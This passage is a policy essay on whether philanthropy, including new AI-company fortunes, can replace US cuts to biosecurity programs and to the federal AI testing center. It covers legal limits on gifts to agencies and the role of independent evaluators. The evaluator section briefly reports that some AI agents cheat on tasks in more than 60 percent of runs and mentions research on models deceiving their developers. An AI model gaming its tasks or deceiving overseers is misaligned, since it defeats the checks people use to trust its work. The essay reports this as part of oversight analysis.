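It is also unclear whether the trial would have gone ahead without CEPI. Moderna had arranged a month earlier to borrow up to $1.5 billion, so it might have paid for the trial itself. But it did not expect to break even until 2028, and a vaccine for a pandemic that may never come has few commercial buyers. CEPI probably at least made the trial happen sooner, and it secured a promise of doses for poorer countries.

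### Private means beside public gaps

Many people in philanthropy say that donors could never fill the gap. The standard comparison comes from the Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows*. American foundations gave $24.3 billion for development abroad between 2016 and 2019, or about $6 billion a year. By September 2025, the administration's proposed and enacted cuts to the main foreign aid accounts totaled about $8.3 billion. Even if the foundations had redirected a full year of that giving to replace the cuts, they would have fallen more than $2 billion short.

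That comparison is right about scale, but it overstates the gap and uses an old figure for giving. The $8.3 billion includes cuts the administration had only proposed, and Congress later rejected most of those in global health. Foundations also give more now than they did in 2019. But the $6 billion was already paying for other work, so foundations could have redirected far less than that.

The gaps vary enormously across the programs most relevant to biosecurity and AI. The table compares each one with a year of private giving in a related field.

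| Gap | Size | Private giving to compare | Gap as a share of that giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed and enacted cuts to foreign aid, September 2025 | $8.3 billion | US foundations' development giving, about $6 billion a year | About 140% |
| Medical countermeasures, fiscal 2027–2029 | $33.5 billion, or about $11.2 billion a year | The same $6 billion | More than 180% |
| Congress's cut to the health security account, fiscal 2026 | $84 million | Coefficient's biosecurity grants, more than $150 million in 2026 | Up to 56% |
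| CAISI, from $15 million to a fully equipped center | $69 million a year | Coefficient's AI safety grants, more than $1 billion expected in 2026 | Up to 7% |
| CAISI, from $15 million to a limited center | $11 million a year | The same | About 1% |

The countermeasure figures come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR, the federal preparedness office, estimates that four health agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures between fiscal 2025 and 2029. If Congress kept spending at the level the administration proposed for 2026, the agencies would have $33.5 billion less than that. Dividing the gap by five would suggest $6.7 billion a year. But the estimate assumes almost no shortfall in the first two years, so nearly all of the $33.5 billion falls in the last three:

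$33.5 billion ÷ 3 years = about $11.2 billion a year

More than four-fifths of the gap ($27.9 billion) is at BARDA, the part of ASPR that pays companies to develop products and then makes the first purchases. The stockpile accounts for another $4.2 billion. Governments are almost the only buyers of anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and ASPR warns that products the government has paid to develop may be lost if there isn't enough money to buy and store them. A foundation could pay for a trial, as CEPI did, but the continuing cost of buying and replacing stocks is much larger.

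Most of the $33.5 billion gap is spending that Congress has never funded, so donors who helped close it would mainly be financing an expansion rather than replacing cuts. ASPR drew up the estimate without considering competing priorities, and it says that appropriations have never met all the requirements. The 2026 proposal kept the four agencies' total at about $6.7 billion, the same as in 2025, but it would have taken $365 million from BARDA and $230 million from the stockpile while giving the National Institutes of Health $645 million more. Backfilling the cuts to BARDA and the stockpile would have cost $595 million a year.

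The same distinction applies to development aid. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy Is Too Small to Save the World* points out that aid and philanthropy together supply one dollar for every 20 that the UN's development goals require. That shortfall existed before the cuts, so it is a poor argument against replacing a particular loss.

CAISI is at the other extreme. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what the center would need to carry out the tasks in the White House's AI Action Plan. It listed the staff for each task, assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, and checked its numbers against organizations such as the British institute. A center limited to running basic tests and drafting simple standards would cost $26 million a year, while one equipped for every task would cost $84 million. The largest part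 of the $84 million, $24.6 million, would go to designing new tests and standards.

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The administration's $27 million request would cover the limited version, but the House committee's $15 million would leave it $11 million short. The equipped version would need $69 million more than the center has now. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, so $69 million is about six days of giving at that month's pace. Donors clearly have enough money to expand the center, but the law limits how they may fund a federal agency, and money would not make officials publish the center's results.

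The health security account is between these two. One large donor could have covered Congress's $84 million cut for fiscal 2026, but the money that agencies delayed or withheld was a much bigger problem for the laboratories.

### Do AI fortunes change the answer?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its founders, staff and a company fund have promised to give away stock worth far more than any existing foundation's annual budget, but very little of that stock has been sold for cash yet.

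The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026). The company owns the fund and has not said when distributions will start. Employees have separately pledged about $23 billion in stock, by TechCrunch's estimate, and the company would add some $53 billion in matching shares. Most of these employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their stock until spring 2027. Even then, many of the gifts may first go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

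The seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their personal shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values these pledges at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put their value at $79 billion, using the last private share price. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. They may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their stock.

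| Source | Pledged or set aside | When it becomes available | Granted or committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares (November 23) | No timetable | – |
| Anthropic staff and company match | About $76 billion in shares (at $95 each) | Mostly from spring 2027 | – |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion in shares (at $83 each), revocable | Up to a year after the November 2026 offering | – |
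| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience | At least $1 billion across all programs over about a year | $100 million in community grants; more than $125 million for health data |
| Coefficient Giving | – | Giving now | More than $1 billion for AI safety expected in 2026; more than $150 million for biosecurity so far |

All of the Anthropic figures depend on the share price. Excluding the founders, the total changes by about $1.6 billion for every dollar change in the price, which is more than twice what Congress gave the health security account for 2026. By December 4 the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). At that price the Public Benefit Fund would hold about $102 billion. A charity that planned its budget around either the offer-price figure or the December figure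 would be taking a large risk.

Anthropic has begun to give on a smaller scale. It has committed $200 million to research on AI and the labor market, $150 million to a program that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. None of these commitments replaces a canceled health or security program.

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means reducing the risks of AI. It expects to invest at least $1 billion over about a year in these and other fields. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the $25 billion. Separately from its work on disease, the foundation gave away $50 million in two rounds through its first community fund (OpenAI Foundation, *Update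 on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026) and announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

The closest the foundation has come to backfilling is a program to create and preserve public health data. It announced more than $125 million for the program in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). The paper's examples are new data for designing drugs, records from failed drug programs, and cancer vaccine research. Its reasoning is that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for data everyone can use, which would apply just as well to disease surveillance.

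In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' share consists of credits and access to their models rather than money. These could be very useful for designing tests, but they can't cover expenses such as a driver's wages at a laboratory in Ituri.

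Coefficient Giving has the largest record of grants in these fields. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but it also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. Much of the new money is stock in the companies whose AI models need testing, so anyone who asks donors like these to pay for the tests has to consider the conflict of interest.

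The argument that private donors could never afford to fill the gap was sound in September 2025, but the new fortunes may soon make it wrong. At the November 23 price, the Anthropic fund, the staff pledges and the match are worth about $144 billion. The entire countermeasure gap is 23 percent of that. If the owners gave away 5 percent a year, they would spend about $7 billion, or nearly $10 billion at the December price, which is still less than the $11.2 billion a year that ASPR says is missing. But they could choose to spend faster. Pollard cites an estimate that people at leading US AI companies intend to give $37 billion or more a year, over four times the $8.3 billion in aid cuts.

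Very large gifts over three or four years, to causes the donors have not yet chosen, would still be a poor basis for planning a stockpile. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe." Kumar Garg, whose organization matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending charitable money well is hard. Recipients also need time to grow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing, including work on a supply chain for the mobile phones people need to receive the payments.

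Timing matters even more for backfilling, because a laboratory that can last only three months without support needed money in 2025 or 2026, and most of the new money will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. An established donor could help by granting more now and less after the new money arrives. Coefficient seems to be doing something similar in global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more money to become available for this kind of work.

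### What the money would otherwise do

A dollar spent on backfilling has an opportunity cost, meaning the good it would have done in its best other use. For GiveWell this is unusually explicit. It compares every program with a fixed benchmark of good done per dollar, and GiveWell (2025) had set its threshold for funding at eight times that benchmark. A backfill grant of amount *A* that does *m* times as much good as the benchmark therefore gains or loses, compared with GiveWell's marginal grant:

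*A* × (*m* − 8)

A canceled clinic program rated at 6 would do plenty of good, but giving it $1 million would mean giving up benefits worth $2 million at the benchmark rate. This is probably why GiveWell spent only 13 percent of its 2025 money responding to the cuts.

A guarantee can have a much lower opportunity cost than a grant. If a donor promises to pay for six campaigns at $1 million each, and the government ends up paying for five, the donor spends $1 million and can use the other $5 million elsewhere. The malaria campaigns followed roughly this pattern, though GiveWell also paid for preparations. But the donor has to keep the full $6 million available until the government decides.

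Covering Congress's $84 million cut to health security would have taken more than Coefficient's entire 2025 biosecurity budget of $65 million, but it would take a little over half of the 2026 budget. In 2025, Coefficient would have had to give up nearly all its work on the worst pandemics, a field where governments spend little, to support general outbreak work for which Congress still provides more than $600 million a year. That would have been a bad trade for a donor focused on extreme risks. With the much larger 2026 budget, paying for a few of the most important laboratories looks more reasonable.

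Coefficient's global health money has other uses. Its grants for people and farm animals passed $400 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health &amp; Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). One company it supported has distributed 3 million sickle cell tests in 40 countries, and advocates it funds won better conditions for hundreds of millions of chickens in Europe. A donor who values those results would need a strong reason to move the money to a program that Congress may fund again next year.

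Fast growth in a donor's budget lowers the opportunity cost of backfilling, at least for a while. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts that its grants may approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and GiveWell is hiring researchers to find enough good programs. Each additional grant is usually less valuable than the last, so a canceled program that missed the threshold in 2025 might pass it in 2027. International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) expects much of the AI money to go to global health and notes that many of the donors rely on advisers such as GiveWell and Coefficient. If so, a few research teams' estimates of the value of disease surveillance could determine whether it gets any of this money.

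New donors can give without taking money from other charities. Rosenbaum told Beaty that the most important dollar PRO could move was one that somebody "might otherwise not spend" or would hold on to. Jacob and Annie Ma-Weaver, a San Francisco couple in their thirties, gave more than $1 million to PRO's projects after the cuts pushed them to start their charitable giving early. No other charity lost a grant in 2025 because of their gifts, though the couple may have less to give later.

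## Which functions can private money take over, and which need a government?

Some of the work at stake needs only money and skilled people. Some also needs access that a company, hospital or foreign ministry can refuse, and some depends on legal powers, classified information or diplomatic standing that only a government has. The table sorts twelve functions this way, roughly from the easiest for a donor to take over to the hardest.

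| Function | What it requires besides money and skill | What a donor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage vaccine trial | A regulator's permission, for which any sponsor can apply | Pay for the trial |
| Review of the evidence on vaccines | Nothing | Pay for the review |
| Testing an AI model that anyone can download | Nothing | Pay for the tests and publish the results |
| Sample transport and technician training abroad | The health ministry's cooperation | Pay for most of it |
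| Household health surveys | The host government's consent | Pay for most of it |
| AI testing standards | Acceptance by industry and agencies | Pay experts to draft the standards and try them out |
| Patient data during an outbreak | Access from ministries and hospitals | Pay for collection, without any power to compel sharing |
| Testing an unreleased AI model | Access from the developer | Pay the testers, who work on the developer's terms |
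| Securing pathogen collections abroad | Usually an agreement between governments | Pay for equipment, training and costs the government may not cover |
| Testing whether an AI model helps design nuclear weapons | Classified information and secure computers | Very little |
| Screening and quarantine at the border | Legal power over travelers | Pay for voluntary testing |
| Blocking the release or export of a dangerous AI model | Legal power over companies | Argue for it |

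A private laboratory could take over much of CAISI's public testing of Chinese models without asking permission, because the strongest AI models that anyone can download are Chinese. Writing standards also depends less on government than it appears to, because private bodies write many American technical standards and a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use those standards where practical. However, donors can't buy NIST's name, which helps a standard spread.

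Outbreak data is harder to assign to either private funders or government. ProMED, an email alert service run by a medical society, warned its readers about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 30, 2019, a day before the city's health authorities announced the outbreak. It relied on volunteers, press reports and a small budget. But a service like ProMED relies mostly on information that has already leaked out. The health ministry holds patient records and virus samples until it decides to share them.

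At the border, CDC already relies on companies to collect and test nasal swabs from arriving passengers who volunteer, and to sample wastewater from aircraft. A foundation could probably pay for this work if the airports agreed, but it could not order a sick passenger into quarantine.

The best precedent for pathogen security comes from nuclear material. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a research institute near Belgrade. The Yugoslav side also wanted help with its spent reactor fuel, but US agencies lacked the authority to pay for that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, gave $5 million, and the uranium went to Russia under heavy guard. The gift was essential, but only governments could have negotiated the handover and protected the convoy.

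Private funders would find it harder to take over the most sensitive AI tests. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that some tests require the complete model, which the tester must protect from foreign spies. Others use secret data, for example on nuclear weapon design. Donors could not supply the security clearances or the weapons data, though several could afford the computing hardware. The memo cites an estimate that such work needs 128 to 512 advanced chips, and at $30,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $15 million.

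### Why an agency can't simply take the money

Even when an agency lacks only money, the law usually stops it from accepting a donor's money. Under the rule against augmentation, an agency may not add outside funds to its appropriation unless a statute specifically allows it. O'Reilly's *Augmentation of Appropriations*, a chapter in a guide to federal spending law, explains that an appropriation also limits how much an agency may do, and that Congress would lose some of its control over the agency if officials could raise more elsewhere.

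The rule applies even to tiny sums. In the 1930s the sponsor of a public works project in Louisiana contributed $60 to supplement the project's federal funds. GAO's *Authority to Accept Cash Donations or Contributions* (1937) denied approval for the deposit because no law let the government accept cash for that purpose.

Federal rules also limit private help with staffing. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress gave them, also bars them from using volunteers except in emergencies or where another law permits it. Private contributions to a federal employee's salary are improper unless a statute authorizes them, according to Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*. A foundation therefore can't top up the pay of CAISI's researchers to match what AI companies offer.

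Congress has made exceptions one agency at a time. An old GAO list includes a statute for gifts to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a mapping agency in the Commerce Department. The secretary of commerce now has general authority to accept gifts that help the department's work, which includes the work of NIST and its center, CAISI. A donor could therefore lawfully offer money for CAISI's tests, but the secretary could decline it.

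### The $130 million gift for military pay

During the government shutdown, on October 23, 2025, the Pentagon used its gift authority to accept $130 million from an anonymous donor, on condition that the money go toward service members' salaries and benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Received $130 Million Anonymous Gift to Pay Troops* (2025). The New York Times reported that the donor was Timothy Mellon, a banking heir who gives heavily to Republicans, according to Coacci's *Meet Timothy Mellon, the reclusive Wyoming billionaire* (2025).

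The Pentagon relied on its general gift statute, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The statute allows gifts for "a school, hospital, library, museum, cemetery, or other institution or organization" under the department's control, and for wounded service members and employees, their families and the survivors of those who died. It does not list ordinary pay for the whole force.

The Pentagon's best argument is probably that the Army is an "organization" and that the statute lets the department spend gifts without further authorization. But if the Army counted as an organization, the statute would have no reason to list schools and cemeteries. The statute also forbids any gift whose use would violate other legal limits on the program, including those in the Antideficiency Act. Budget expert Bill Hoagland said in a CNN report carried by KION that the act explicitly prohibits using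 donations to cover a lapse in appropriations.

Seven Democratic senators made the same legal objection in a November letter published by the Office of Senator Kim (2025). They also asked how the department had checked that an anonymous donor was not seeking Pentagon contracts or passing on foreign money. They argued that the military serves the American people and not any individual, so private pay damages the institution even if the donor wants nothing in return.

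The $130 million gift came to about $100 for each active-duty service member, or a third of one day's pay for the force, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump to Use $130 Million Anonymous Donation to Help Pay Troops* (2025). Earlier that month, Trump had told the Pentagon to meet the October 15 payroll from other funds. That order removed one of the pressures on Congress to end the shutdown, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump orders Pentagon to use available funds to pay troops* pointed out.

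The same $130 million would pay for IFP's fully equipped version of CAISI for about a year and a half, so the military gift is a poor guide to how much private money can achieve at a small agency. It better illustrates how the law works in practice. An administration can interpret its legal authority broadly to accept a gift it wants, and few people could show the personal harm required to sue. It can also refuse a gift without giving a reason.

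### Foundations attached to agencies

For some agencies, Congress has set up a separate nonprofit that raises private money for the agency's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* covers several, including the foundations for CDC and the National Institutes of Health. CDC reports that its foundation managed hundreds of programs in the United States and 77 other countries in one year.

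Some of that money goes to CDC itself, usually in modest amounts. CDC (2026) lists its gifts from the foundation in fiscal 2025, including $450,000 for tracking children's nutrition, $325,361 for research on dangerous viruses in a maximum-security laboratory, and $8,000 for a collection of malaria specimens. Eight of the listed gifts total about $1.3 million, or 0.014 percent of CDC's appropriation that year. These gifts extend CDC scientists' existing projects and could not replace a sizable program that had been canceled.

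The foundation's projects also depend on the agency's leaders. The CDC Foundation's *Public-Private Partnerships and Conflict of Interest Guidelines* explains that officials at several levels of CDC review each project, which must fit the agency's mission and priorities. This protects CDC from donors who want to buy a result, but it also means a donor can't use the foundation to keep CDC's own scientists working on a subject if the agency's leaders lose interest in it.

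NIST has no foundation, but the EPIC Act would create one so that companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST such as CAISI. IFP, which favors the bill, expects the foundation to be useful for large fellowship programs and partnerships with industry, because private money is more flexible. But IFP says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. In its 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists likewise treats a NIST foundation as a supplement in case Congress provides too little money.

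Members of Congress introduced the EPIC Act in the last Congress and again in this one. It had not passed when IFP published its analysis in 2026, and it will expire if it is still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Supporters also have no obvious larger bill to attach it to. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft that would set CAISI's duties in law, has no section on a NIST foundation. The draft would allow donations of cash, services and property to a separate federal project that would provide researchers with computing power and data.

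A donor can help with staff more quickly. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years at a time, with a possible extension. The home institution may keep paying all or part of the salary, and a foundation can support the institution. This is a lawful way around the ban on topping up federal pay. But IFP calls such loans "piecemeal" and thinks they could not staff even the limited version of CAISI.

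### What a gift could not change at CAISI

None of these channels would restore CAISI's lost remit or its freedom to publish, because officials would still control both. An employee on loan from a university works under the same instructions as other staff. A NIST foundation could pay for an excellent evaluation that officials then choose not to publish.

A donor could make publication a condition of the gift, but the department might refuse the money. If it accepted and later classified the results, the donor could perhaps ask for a refund, but would be unlikely to force the department to release them.

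NIST also has more money available than CAISI's budget suggests. According to IFP, about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion main research account is flexible, and the department has another fund for one-time investments. The administration could double CAISI's budget by moving about 2 percent of the account's flexible money. It has not done so, which suggests that a donor's $15 million would pay for something officials could already have bought.

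### The private evaluators

A donor who wants public test results therefore has to look outside the government. The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its funding has come mostly from donations, the largest of them through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by TED. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

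Others have more mixed funding. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users and developers, started in London in 2023 with about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and has also done paid work for AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit founded in 2024, builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, is a company funded by venture capital, and its investors in 2025 included Anthropic.

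Until recently these groups mostly saw what a developer chose to show them shortly before a release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

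It is reasonable to let a company redact parts of a report that might otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to get around a safeguard. But readers can't see what the company removed, so they have to trust the evaluator to protest if a redaction hides something important. Delaying a report can be just as damaging, because a warning about a model is much less useful once a newer model has replaced it.

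Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner has a legal right to be there, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behavior. METR can only publish, Anthropic could end the arrangement, and a company with something to hide has no obligation to start one.

The government also relies on developers to share models voluntarily. The June 2026 executive order asks them to share certain powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government's advantages are its secret data and its power to act on a bad result, for instance with the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models.

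The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the government's classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centers that the government funds but outsiders run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The contracts that restrict their outside work would probably also keep out most philanthropic money, so donors would do better to advocate for this idea than to try to fund it.

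Private testers are better at publishing. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often named AI agents cheat on their tasks. The best model cheated in under 1 percent of runs and the worst in more than 60 percent. The tracker is close to the regular public comparisons that CAISI has mostly stopped issuing. But Gray Swan also sells services to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

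The White House has created new demand for outside auditors. On September 29, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord that Trump called morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

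Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, while minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check. They will also work for the companies they audit, much as credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

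Donors could usefully pay for the methods that every auditor needs, or fund a few evaluators who take no fees from companies and can check the work of the auditors who do. This would produce informed public criticism, but without a law, the companies could still ignore it.

### Vaccine panels and state alliances

Public health has produced two kinds of substitute since 2025, and only one of them is private.

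In June 2025 Health Secretary Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises CDC on vaccines. By then the University of Minnesota had started the Vaccine Integrity Project, with money from a foundation set up by the Walmart heir Christy Walton. Its scientists reviewed the evidence on COVID-19, flu and RSV vaccines that August, in time for the winter season. The American Academy of Pediatrics also published its own vaccine schedule, which recommended COVID-19 shots for the youngest children when CDC did not.

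This worked quickly and at little cost as a replacement for scientific advice, but the legal effects of the federal committee's votes are harder to replace. Most private insurers must cover a vaccine that the committee recommends once CDC adopts the recommendation, and a federal program that buys vaccines for about half of American children also follows the committee's votes. A private panel can advise pediatricians on the evidence, but it can't require that program to buy a vaccine.

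Other institutions have filled part of this gap. In September 2025 the main association of health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine that was on the federal list that month. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board voted to let pharmacists follow medical societies' recommendations as well as the CDC's. Both decisions gave private advice some practical effect.

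State governments are the other substitute for federal programs. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025 and issued joint vaccine recommendations within weeks. Several northeastern states and New York City formed a similar group. In October, 15 governors started the Governors Public Health Alliance, with support from the nonprofit GovAct, to share information about threats and coordinate their preparations. In January 2026, as the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO, California announced that it was joining WHO's outbreak response network.

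States have legal powers that donors lack, such as licensing pharmacists, setting school vaccine requirements and ordering quarantines within their borders. A donor who supplies a few epidemiologists to a state health department therefore adds expertise to an agency that already has the legal power to act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, six CDC Foundation employees worked for New Hampshire on case investigations and data at no charge to the state. In the agreement, published by the New Hampshire Secretary of State (2020), officials said that no other organization was offering this kind of help for free.

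The alliances also have gaps. All 15 governors were Democrats, so the alliances do the least for children in states whose governments are most skeptical of vaccines. State health departments also depend heavily on CDC grants and on the CDC's laboratories, which can identify rare pathogens that most states can't. An alliance of states has no embassies in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It could learn of an Ebola outbreak through WHO, but it would struggle to send a team without federal help.

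### Who chose the donors?

The objections to Mellon's gift were partly about the law and partly about power. In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich made a similar complaint about philanthropy in general, arguing that large foundations fit poorly in a democracy. A company that serves people badly loses customers and a politician can lose an election, but a foundation faces neither risk. The public also subsidizes its choices through tax deductions.

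Reich still defends foundations, partly because they can try long, risky experiments that companies and governments avoid, and leave voters to adopt the ones that work. This is a rather weak argument for backfilling, because a donor who replaces a canceled program is continuing something the government has already tried and dropped. It is a much stronger argument for funding a new kind of AI evaluation.

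Backfilling has a democratic defense in many of the 2025 cases, because Congress, which is also elected, appropriated money that the executive branch then delayed or withheld. A donor who keeps a laboratory open during such a dispute is acting in line with the law Congress passed. The defense is weaker when both branches have agreed to the cut, through a rescission or a lower appropriation. Even then, nobody has to obey a private laboratory or believe its results, so running one is an ordinary civic activity, like publishing a newspaper that the government dislikes.

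The objection is much stronger when donors pay people who work inside the government. *A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office* (Thompson, 2022) reported in Politico that a charity of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of two officials in the White House science office. The office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns about its ties to Schmidt, who had large investments in technology. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies whose program, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, relied on money from Open Philanthropy. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer lawmakers toward speculative dangers and rules that would favor the largest AI companies.

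Open Philanthropy replied that it had no say in choosing Horizon's fellows or where they worked. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellows in Congress since 1973, and few people object to a chemist who spends a year advising a senator. The best reply is probably that, without donor-funded fellows, agencies that can't match industry salaries will get more of their technical advice from the companies they are supposed to oversee.

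That reply justifies having fellows, but not hiding who pays them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would allow fellows who are not federal employees to work on AI for an agency, but only after the fellow and the agency's head certify that the fellow will not perform functions reserved for officials. Inspectors general would audit the arrangement every year and name everyone who paid for each fellow's work. These rules would add some paperwork for an honest program, and they would have exposed the Schmidt arrangement.

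Disclosure has also been a weak point for agency foundations. House appropriators complained that the CDC and NIH foundations had failed to follow Congress's instruction to report the source and amount of every gift, according to AJMC's *Congress Addresses Transparency Issues Raised by the FNIH and CDC Foundation*. The CDC Foundation does publish a list of programs with their funders. One entry is a study in Botswana of the antibodies that women with HIV develop after HPV vaccination, funded by the Gates Foundation and Copan Diagnostics, which makes swabs for collecting samples. There may be nothing wrong with that funding, but readers can judge it only because the foundation published the names.

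Private AI evaluators don't hold public office, so for now they have a lighter duty to explain themselves. That could change quickly if the White House accord becomes law, as its text says it eventually might. Evaluators that a handful of donors chose to build up could then end up doing work the law requires. An evaluator that wants the public to trust its verdict on Anthropic or OpenAI would be wise to limit how much of its budget comes from those companies' shareholders, and to publish the figure.

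## Why might filling a gap lead to further cuts?

A donor may have the money, the access and a good democratic case for running a canceled program, and still worry about how officials will react to the rescue. The argument that a rescue invites further cuts has four steps:

1. A cut that causes visible harm has a political price. Newspapers report it, constituents complain, and members of Congress ask questions.
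2. A donor who takes over the program removes some of the harm.
3. The cut then costs the officials behind it less than it otherwise would have.
4. Those officials, or others who were watching, become more willing to cut again and less willing to restore the money.

Officials can make further cuts without being cynical. A budget officer who can afford only one of two clinics may sensibly drop the one that a foundation has offered to support. But the foundation then pays for care that the government would otherwise have bought.

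### Two payers and one program

In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, such as disease surveillance. Suppose several people voluntarily pay for the same public good, and each cares only about the total amount provided and their own spending on other things. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) proved that moving income from one of these people to another doesn't change the total amount provided.

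Two hypothetical foundations support the same laboratory network, and each has $60 million to spend. Each gives until the network's total budget equals the money that foundation has left for other work. They each give $20 million, so the network gets $40 million and each foundation keeps $40 million. If $10 million moves from the first foundation to the second, the first cuts its gift to $10 million, the second raises its gift to $30 million, and the network still gets $40 million.

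The total stays the same only if the transfer is among people who already contribute and all of them go on contributing, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020). If $30 million moves instead, the first foundation gives nothing and cannot cut any further. The second now has $90 million and gives $45 million, so the total changes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian worked out this more general case in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Warr's proof also covers only one privately funded public good, while real donors and governments choose among many.

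Economists have mostly used this theory to ask whether public funding reduces private giving. According to *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996), if the government taxes a contributor to a public good by a small amount and spends the proceeds on that good, the contributor gives that much less. Backfilling raises the reverse worry, that private giving reduces public funding.

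Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, modeled this reverse effect. If a government cares only about total funding, it spends a dollar less for each dollar donated. Suppose the government wants a laboratory to have $10 million a year and pays all of it. If a donor gives $3 million, the government cuts its funding to $7 million.

By the same logic, a gift adds more after a deep cut. Suppose the government now thinks the laboratory needs only $4 million, and a donor gives $6 million to bring it back to $10 million. The government withdraws its $4 million, leaving the laboratory with $6 million. The donor has added $2 million, a third of the gift. If the government had already stopped paying, it would have nothing to withdraw, and the whole $6 million would be additional that year. The gift could still discourage officials from restoring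 public funding.

Heutel acknowledges that it is doubtful that governments are this benevolent. Officials may also want to spend public money for its own sake, for instance because contractors lobby for it, in which case they would probably cut less in response to a gift. A gift can even attract public money if officials take it as a sign that a program is good. Heutel's estimates are too imprecise to show which effect is larger.

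### The Samaritan's dilemma

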